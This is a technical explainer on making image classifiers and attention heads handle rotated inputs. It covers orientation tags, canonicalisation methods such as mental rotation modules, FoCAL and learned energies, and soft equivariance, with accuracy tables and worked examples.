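A model with room for six components can fit the first two blocks, which take up four places and capture a signal of 2.92. A symmetric model must leave the other two places empty, because the third block needs five. A model that doesn't have to be symmetric can fill them with any two components of the third block, which raises the signal to 3.64 and makes the model more accurate but no longer symmetric. With room for nine components, all three blocks fit, and there is no longer a conflict between accuracy and symmetry.

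In general, if U is the signal of the best individual components that fit and I is the signal of the best whole blocks that fit, staying symmetric increases the expected error by

(U − I) / (2σ²),

where σ² is the amount of random noise in the correct answers. The error here is log loss, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. In the example, the increase is 0.36/σ².

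This applies to attention heads, the units that compare items in a transformer, because they work in a similar way. A head reduces each of two items to a list of k numbers, multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. The comparison has only k products, however complex the calculation that produces the lists.

Chlon and Chlon trained small heads to compare random directions in space, with k from 1 to 20. When trained to match the correct comparison scores directly, the heads were almost perfectly symmetric at k = 1, 4, 9 and 16, where whole blocks fit exactly, and clearly asymmetric at every other size. The amount of asymmetry closely matched the theory.

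Attention in a real transformer also turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to 1. When these weights were nearly equal, the theory still predicted the results at the sizes tested. When a few items received most of the weight, asymmetric heads beat every head built from whole blocks at 16 of the 20 sizes. At k = 10, however, training produced an asymmetric head that was worse than the best symmetric head of the same size, so limited capacity cannot explain that asymmetry.

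The proof and the tests concern the kind of comparison that attention heads make, and the tests used three-dimensional directions, not image classifiers. The theory covers rotations of a flat picture only if mirroring the picture also leaves the correct answer unchanged. It also applies only when a model compares two items through a limited comparison. A model that processes one item at a time can sometimes compute an invariant quantity, such as the length of an arrow, with a single unit.

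It is unknown whether limited capacity makes skin or tissue classifiers inconsistent. On PCam, giving the ordinary network trained with augmentation seven times as many weights lowered its accuracy from 88.1% to 87.2%, so its accuracy was probably not limited by a shortage of weights. But this comparison measured accuracy, not how often labels change when an image is rotated. A more direct test would train classifiers of increasing size on the same tissue patches and count how many labels change after a quarter-turn, which requires no interpolation.

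## Making a trained classifier tolerate rotation

Most teams that use an image classifier can't afford to train a new one with built-in rotation symmetry. They can still straighten the pictures before classifying them, or adjust the trained weights slightly. Some teams need neither, because their own software turns the pictures sideways and they can fix that instead.

### Orientation tags that software ignores

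A phone often saves a photograph sideways and stores a correction value in the file's Exif metadata, as Schilli explains in *Adjusting cell phone photo orientation with Go*. Unless an app reads this orientation tag and turns the picture before displaying it, the picture appears on its side or upside down.

Slashdot's *The Dumb Reason Your Fancy Computer Vision App Isn't Working* quotes a 2019 example from the programmer Adam Geitgey. The public demo of Google's Vision service mishandled the orientation tag on a photograph of animals, so the photograph reached the model sideways. The model found some of the animals but labelled them only "Animal". This is a single picture, but Apte and colleagues found a similar drift towards vaguer labels when they rotated street photographs.

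Some software still ignores a photograph's orientation tag. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) examines five models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs. In October 2026, only one of them, MapAnything, applied the tag. Turning the sideways photographs upright raised Depth Anything 3's score for locating the camera from 0.48 to 0.75 on one group of scenes, but lowered the score of another model, π³, from 0.80 to 0.66. These models don't assign labels, so the figures are weak evidence about classifiers.

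Tags can also be missing or wrong. The original files in ETH3D, a collection that researchers use to test such models, include 34 sideways photographs whose tags all mark them as upright. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) reports an audit of 726 test pictures, of which 111 had a tag specifying a quarter-turn, two had a tag specifying a half-turn, and 177 had no Exif data. The researchers' software had ignored the tags, so they corrected it and reran their procedure on 28 pictures.

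Reading the orientation tag takes almost no computation and should come first. If the tag is missing or wrong, or the camera was tilted by only a few degrees, a program has to work out the angle from the picture itself.

### Estimate the angle, turn the picture back, classify it

Canonicalisation has three steps. A program estimates the picture's angle, turns the picture back by that angle, and passes the result to the unchanged classifier. If a(x) is the estimated angle of picture x and f is the classifier, then

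label = f(x turned by −a(x)).

If someone turns the picture by another 40 degrees and the estimated angle also rises by exactly 40 degrees, the classifier receives the same straightened picture as before and returns the same label. The label can still be wrong, for instance if the estimate is always off by 180 degrees.

The following numbers are invented. A classifier is right on 80% of upright pictures and 50% of turned ones, and the angle estimate is right for 95% of pictures, whatever their position. After straightening, accuracy on all pictures is

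0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 50% = 78.5%.

Turned pictures gain 28.5 points, and pictures that were already upright lose 1.5 points because the program sometimes turns them by mistake.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many pictures arrive turned. Let U be the accuracy on upright pictures, T the accuracy on turned ones, q the share of correct angle estimates and s the share of turned pictures. Straightening helps if

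qU + (1 − q)T > (1 − s)U + sT,

which simplifies to s > 1 − q whenever U is larger than T. The two accuracies drop out. Straightening pays off when turned pictures are more common than wrong angle estimates, which in the example means more than 5% of pictures. For an angle detector as accurate as Joshi and Guerzhoy's, the threshold would be 1.5% on scenes and 7.5% on Flickr photographs.

The formula assumes that straightening a picture does not degrade it and that pictures with wrong angle estimates are as easy to classify as any others. In practice, straightening crops and blurs pictures, which makes the result somewhat worse. Pictures whose angles are hard to estimate may also be hard to classify, which could shift the result either way.

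### Artificial mental rotation

*Efficient Rotation Invariance in Deep Neural Networks through Artificial Mental Rotation* (Tuggener, Stadelmann and Schmidhuber, 2023) presents a canonicaliser inspired by a 1971 psychology experiment. Shepard and Metzler showed people pairs of three-dimensional figures and asked whether the shapes were the same. The time people needed grew in proportion to the angle between the figures, which suggests that they mentally rotated one of them.

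Their module estimates how far a picture has been rotated. It attaches to a trained classifier, takes features from five of the classifier's stages, and has 360 outputs, one for each whole-degree angle. To train it, the researchers froze the classifier's weights, rotated upright pictures by random angles, and had the module predict each angle. In use, the picture passes through the classifier twice. The module uses the first pass to estimate the angle. The picture is then straightened, and the classifier labels it on the second pass.

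They covered the corners of every picture, leaving a circle, so that turning a picture neither removed content nor left telltale gaps. These are the average ImageNet accuracies for three ResNets:

| Method | Upright | Averaged over all angles | Share of turned pictures needed to beat ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6% | 50.7% | – |
| Training on turned pictures | 67.4% | 66.4% | 30% |
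| Ordinary training plus module | 72.8% | 73.3% | 7.5% |

The formula gives 73.4% accuracy on rotated pictures for an estimator that is right 95% of the time, and the module reached 73.3%. The module's break-even share is a little higher than 5% because accuracy on upright pictures fell slightly more than the formula predicts.

The module's advantage over augmentation is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Both versions of the classifier trained for 100 epochs (complete passes through the data), although the augmented one had to learn every angle, which takes longer. The module's lead on turned pictures also shrank in larger networks, from 8.7 points with ResNet-18, the smallest of the three, to 3.7 with ResNet-152.

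The module depends on the classifier's features keeping information about the angle. With ResNet-18, early features were by far the most useful for estimating it, and those from the last stages were much less so. On Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of car models, rotating the pictures cut average accuracy from 86.7% to 16.5%, and the module raised it to 79.6%. But with several of the larger networks, the module did worse near upright than at other angles. Tuggener and colleagues suspect that a large network trained on few pictures develops early filters that keep only what it needs to name an upright car, and so lose information about the angle.

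An estimator trained on images rotated by software might also rely on traces the software leaves. To check this, the researchers printed seven ImageNet pictures, turned the prints by hand in 30-degree steps and photographed them. A ResNet-50 labelled 57% of the 84 photographs correctly on its own and 96% with the module. Seven pictures are too few for a precise estimate, but traces of rotation software cannot explain the improvement.

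A trained module can also work with other models. A module trained on ImageNet straightened pictures for a segmentation network without further training. Rotating the pictures lowered the network's overlap score from 57.6 to 32.7, and straightening them raised it to 55.2. The module estimates one angle for the whole picture, so it can't help when several objects lie at different angles.

### Choosing among turned copies

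A canonicaliser doesn't have to name an angle directly. Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions*, proposed learning the upright form together with the classifier. In one version of the method, a network gives every turned copy of the picture a score, called its energy, and the program keeps the copy with the lowest energy. Here is an example with invented energies:

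| Picture received | As it is | Turned by 90° | Turned by 180° | Turned by 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 2 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Already turned by 90° | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

Both rows contain the same four copies, so the same copy has the lowest energy in each. This works even if the scoring network has no rotation symmetry. It fails if two copies tie for the lowest energy, and it is only approximate when rotating a picture blurs it or cuts off its corners.

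If nothing constrains which position a scoring network picks, it may pick one other than upright, which is a problem for a classifier trained on upright pictures. *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023) tested this with a pre-trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Learned canonicalisation reached 93.0% accuracy on rotated pictures, against 57.8% for a network trained with tilts of up to 10 degrees, but its accuracy on upright pictures was 93.3% instead of 97.0%. Adding a penalty that pulls the chosen position towards the usual one in the training set raised accuracy to 96.1% on upright pictures and 95.1% on rotated ones.

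Later work changed how the program chooses among the rotated copies. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) uses an ordinary network to compare all the copies and trains it to give them clearly different outputs, which makes ties less likely. When two copies have almost equal energies, changing a few pixels can reverse the choice and suddenly turn the picture by 90 degrees. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) addresses this problem by letting the choice depend on the classifier as well as the picture, and shows that the final output then changes continuously.

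### Pre-trained models as judges of what looks normal

All of these methods need training for the task. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* introduces FoCAL, which uses existing large models instead. FoCAL makes eight copies of the picture, 45 degrees apart, and picks the one that looks most typical according to two energy scores, where lower means more typical. For the first, CLIP compares the copy with the names of the possible labels, and the energy is low if one label stands out. For the second, a diffusion model receives the copy with noise added and predicts the noise, and the energy is low if the prediction is good. Both models were trained on vast numbers of mostly upright photographs, so they have the same orientation prior that causes the original errors, and FoCAL uses it to help correct them.

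The following table gives ImageNet accuracy on upright pictures and, after the slash, on pictures turned at random to one of the eight angles.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No straightening | 73.3 / 49.0% | 79.4 / 58.8% | 77.1 / 67.0% |
| Canonicaliser trained on another collection | 63.1 / 59.2% | 63.7 / 60.5% | 72.1 / 69.6% |
| FoCAL | 64.4 / 62.4% | 72.7 / 71.2% | 75.2 / 73.9% |
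| Angle known exactly | 73.3 / 70.8% | 79.4 / 77.4% | 77.1 / 75.3% |

The last row shows that turning and cropping alone lower accuracy by about 2 points. FoCAL comes within 1.4 points of this limit for CLIP but lowers the ResNet-50's upright accuracy by 8.9 points. By these figures, FoCAL improves overall accuracy only if the share of pictures at random angles is at least 22% for CLIP, 35% for the transformer and 40% for the ResNet-50. The threshold for the mental rotation module was 7.5%, although in a different test. A module trained on the right collection may estimate the angle better than a general measure of what looks normal.

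Lindner and colleagues replaced the large models with out-of-distribution scores, which measure how unlike the training data a picture is. They compared about 20 scores and nine ways of searching through the possible changes. The most successful scores measured distance, such as how far the picture's features are from those of the most similar training pictures.

The score used to choose the angle made a large difference in a test with ImageNet objects pasted at random angles onto other backgrounds. A ResNet-50 alone classified 48.0% of these pictures correctly. Choosing the angle by the strength of the classifier's label scores gave 48.3%, while choosing it by distance gave 60.7%. A network can evidently return strong label scores for a badly turned picture, so its confidence is a poor guide to the angle. Averaging the outputs for 16 turned copies, which is similar to voting, gave 54.9%.

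Retraining, where possible, can still work much better. In a test on handwritten digits with random changes of angle, size and slant, the best distance score reached 89.8% without retraining, while a network trained on similarly altered digits reached 98.7%.

Straightening every picture also harms those that don't need it. Lindner and colleagues therefore added a gate. The program searches for a better angle only if the picture looks unusual to begin with, and keeps the result only if it looks more typical than the original. The invented classifier from above shows the effect. Suppose a gated program wrongly turns 1% of upright pictures and correctly straightens 80% of turned ones:

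| Method | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| No straightening | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Always straighten | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Straighten only unusual pictures | 79.7% | 74.0% |

The gated version is the best of the three if between about 1% and 21% of the pictures are rotated, a range that probably includes many ordinary photo collections. In experiments by Lindner and colleagues, gating likewise kept most of the accuracy on unaltered pictures but lost part of the gain on altered ones. Gating also saves time, because the full search takes up to 60 evaluations per picture.

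### Adjusting the weights with a dial

*Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, from March 2026, describes a method that changes the classifier rather than the picture. The method removes the parts of each layer's weights that react most strongly to rotation, then fine-tunes the network (trains it briefly from its existing weights).

In the simplest case, a layer multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds up the products. Let A be the matrix that gives the rate at which x changes when the picture starts to turn. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits the possible weights into separate patterns uᵢ, each with a number σᵢ that measures how strongly its response reacts to a turn. The method keeps only the patterns below a cut-off b:

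w = Σ uᵢ (uᵢ · θ), summed over all i with σᵢ < b,

where θ is the list of numbers that training adjusts.

If the pixels are arranged in a ring, rotation doesn't change a pattern with the same weight all the way round, so its σ is 0. A pattern that repeats once round the ring has a σ of 1, and one that repeats five times has a σ of 5. With b = 2.5, the layer keeps patterns that repeat at most twice and removes the finer ones. Layers whose outputs should rotate with the picture use the same idea, but σ then measures how far a pattern departs from equivariance.

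The researchers set the cut-off by choosing a softness, the share of patterns that the layer keeps. A softness of 0 gives full symmetry and a softness of 1 gives an ordinary layer. For pre-trained networks they use values above 0.7, because stronger filtering destroys too much of what the network has learned.

The guarantee in the title limits how much one layer's output can change. For an invariant layer and rotations in the plane, the change is at most πb plus a remainder, relative to the size of the input and the weights. But the limit is loose. When a rotation only moves values around, this relative change can never exceed 2, so the formula adds nothing once b is above 2/π (about 0.64). At a softness above 0.7, the measured results are probably more informative.

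The researchers tested three pre-trained networks on ImageNet. Each column headed by an angle gives average accuracy on pictures rotated at random by up to that angle in either direction.

| Network and method | Upright | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | Invariance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, original | 81.7% | 79.0% | 77.3% | 74.8% | 72.7% | 0.36 |
| with canonicaliser | 76.5% | 75.9% | 75.8% | 76.0% | 75.9% | 0.15 |
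| with soft equivariance | 82.3% | 81.2% | 80.6% | 79.4% | 77.6% | 0.15 |
| DINOv2, original | 84.3% | 83.6% | 82.8% | 81.8% | 80.4% | 0.13 |
| with canonicaliser | 83.2% | 82.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 0.07 |
| with soft equivariance | 85.3% | 84.8% | 84.4% | 84.1% | 82.7% | 0.05 |
| ResNet-50, original | 77.9% | 75.8% | 75.1% | 73.4% | 70.7% | 0.24 |
| with canonicaliser | 72.1% | 70.9% | 70.9% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 0.24 |
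| with soft equivariance | 78.0% | 76.5% | 75.5% | 73.7% | 71.3% | 0.11 |

The invariance error measures how much the label probabilities change when a picture is rotated by up to 30 degrees. It is the average of Σ p log(p/p′), where p is a label's probability for the original picture and p′ is its probability for the rotated one. The error is given here in hundredths, and it is zero if no probability changes.

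### Do these results refute a trade-off?

All three networks became more accurate on upright pictures and less sensitive to rotation. A single fair counterexample would refute the claim that making a network less sensitive to rotation always lowers its accuracy on upright pictures, but it is doubtful whether the ImageNet comparison is fair enough to count as one.

The paper does not make clear whether the original networks in the ImageNet experiment received the same 15 epochs of fine-tuning as the modified ones. It describes evaluating the released networks directly, but also training "all the models". The fine-tuning includes RandAugment, a set of random distortions that normally contains small rotations. If only the modified networks had this extra training, it could explain much of their lead.

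The CIFAR experiments are better controlled, because every network had the same fine-tuning with random rotations. Soft equivariance changed upright accuracy by 0.0 to 0.3 points. The invariance error fell in all six comparisons, by amounts ranging on CIFAR-100 from negligible for the transformer to about 18% for DINOv2. A mild constraint therefore seems not to reduce accuracy, but the clear accuracy gains on ImageNet may come partly from the extra training.

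The tests also went no further than 60 degrees, so the results don't cover pictures on their side or upside down, where the usual position of things conflicts most with treating all angles alike. Worst-of-ten training had already made a ResNet-50 more tolerant of tilts up to 30 degrees without lowering its upright accuracy. The advantage over the canonicaliser shrinks as the range grows, from 5.3 points at 15 degrees to 1.6 at 60 for the transformer, and to only 0.3 for DINOv2. The canonicaliser's accuracy hardly changes with the angle, so it might well lead at quarter-turns.

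That canonicaliser was also a weak baseline. It was a three-layer network without pre-training, and it lowered the ResNet-50's upright accuracy by nearly 6 points, whereas the mental rotation module lowered a ResNet-50's by only 1.4.

Setting the filter to full symmetry caused a large loss in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a combined measure of upright and rotated accuracy fell from 97.2% to 84.1% for the transformer and from 93.7% to 73.2% for the ResNet-50. This isn't good evidence for a general trade-off between symmetry and accuracy, because the filtering damages weights that were trained without symmetry. The invariant transformers of Nordström and colleagues, which were symmetric from the start of training, lost at most half a point on ImageNet.

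A fairer test would fine-tune the original and the modified network with exactly the same recipe and compare them at all four quarter-turns.

### What each method needs, and what happens to meaningful angles

| Method | What it needs | Work for each picture | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation tag | A correct tag | One classification | Exact if the tag is right |
| Mental rotation module | Training on mostly upright pictures | Two passes through the classifier | None |
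| Learned canonicaliser | Training, often together with the classifier | One extra network, sometimes run on every copy | Same label at every quarter-turn, barring ties |
| FoCAL | CLIP, a diffusion model and a list of possible angles | Eight copies to score, then one classification | Same label at every quarter-turn, barring ties |
| Distance scores | Stored features of training pictures | 17 to 60 evaluations | None |
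| Soft equivariance | Access to the weights and fine-tuning | One classification | A loose limit for each layer |

The methods also differ in what they do to a picture whose angle carries meaning.

Correcting rotation with the orientation tag is the safest method in this respect, because the tag records how the photographer held the camera, not how the object lay. After the correction, a photograph of an overturned car still shows an overturned car, and an arrow pointing left still points left.

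A canonicaliser that works from the picture's content cannot make this distinction. It would put the car back on its wheels and turn every arrow the same way. If it did so consistently, the ceiling for invariant classifiers would apply, and no later stage could recover the direction from the straightened picture alone. However, if the canonicaliser also passes on the angle by which it turned the picture, a later step can combine "arrow" with "turned by 90 degrees" to recover the direction.

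Sixes and nines are harder because an upside-down 9 can look like a 6. Lindner and colleagues point out that when a category has no clear upright pose, the most typical position may not be the correct one. Their gate should give some protection, since a classifier trained on arrows in all directions would not flag any of them as unusual, and the program would leave them as they are. Soft equivariance at high softness keeps most of the patterns that distinguish one angle from another, and a tilt of 30 degrees rarely changes what a picture means.

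In some tasks, even rotating a photograph to match its orientation tag can lower accuracy. *Landscape More Secure Than Portrait?* (2024) describes a network that identifies which camera model took a photograph from faint traces in the pixels. The camera's compression gives some of these traces a direction, and the network's accuracy dropped when the researchers turned the test pictures by 90 degrees. Training on quarter-turned patches made the network tolerate rotation, at a slightly lower accuracy of 93.2%. The researchers deliberately left every photograph as the camera had stored it, even if it was sideways.
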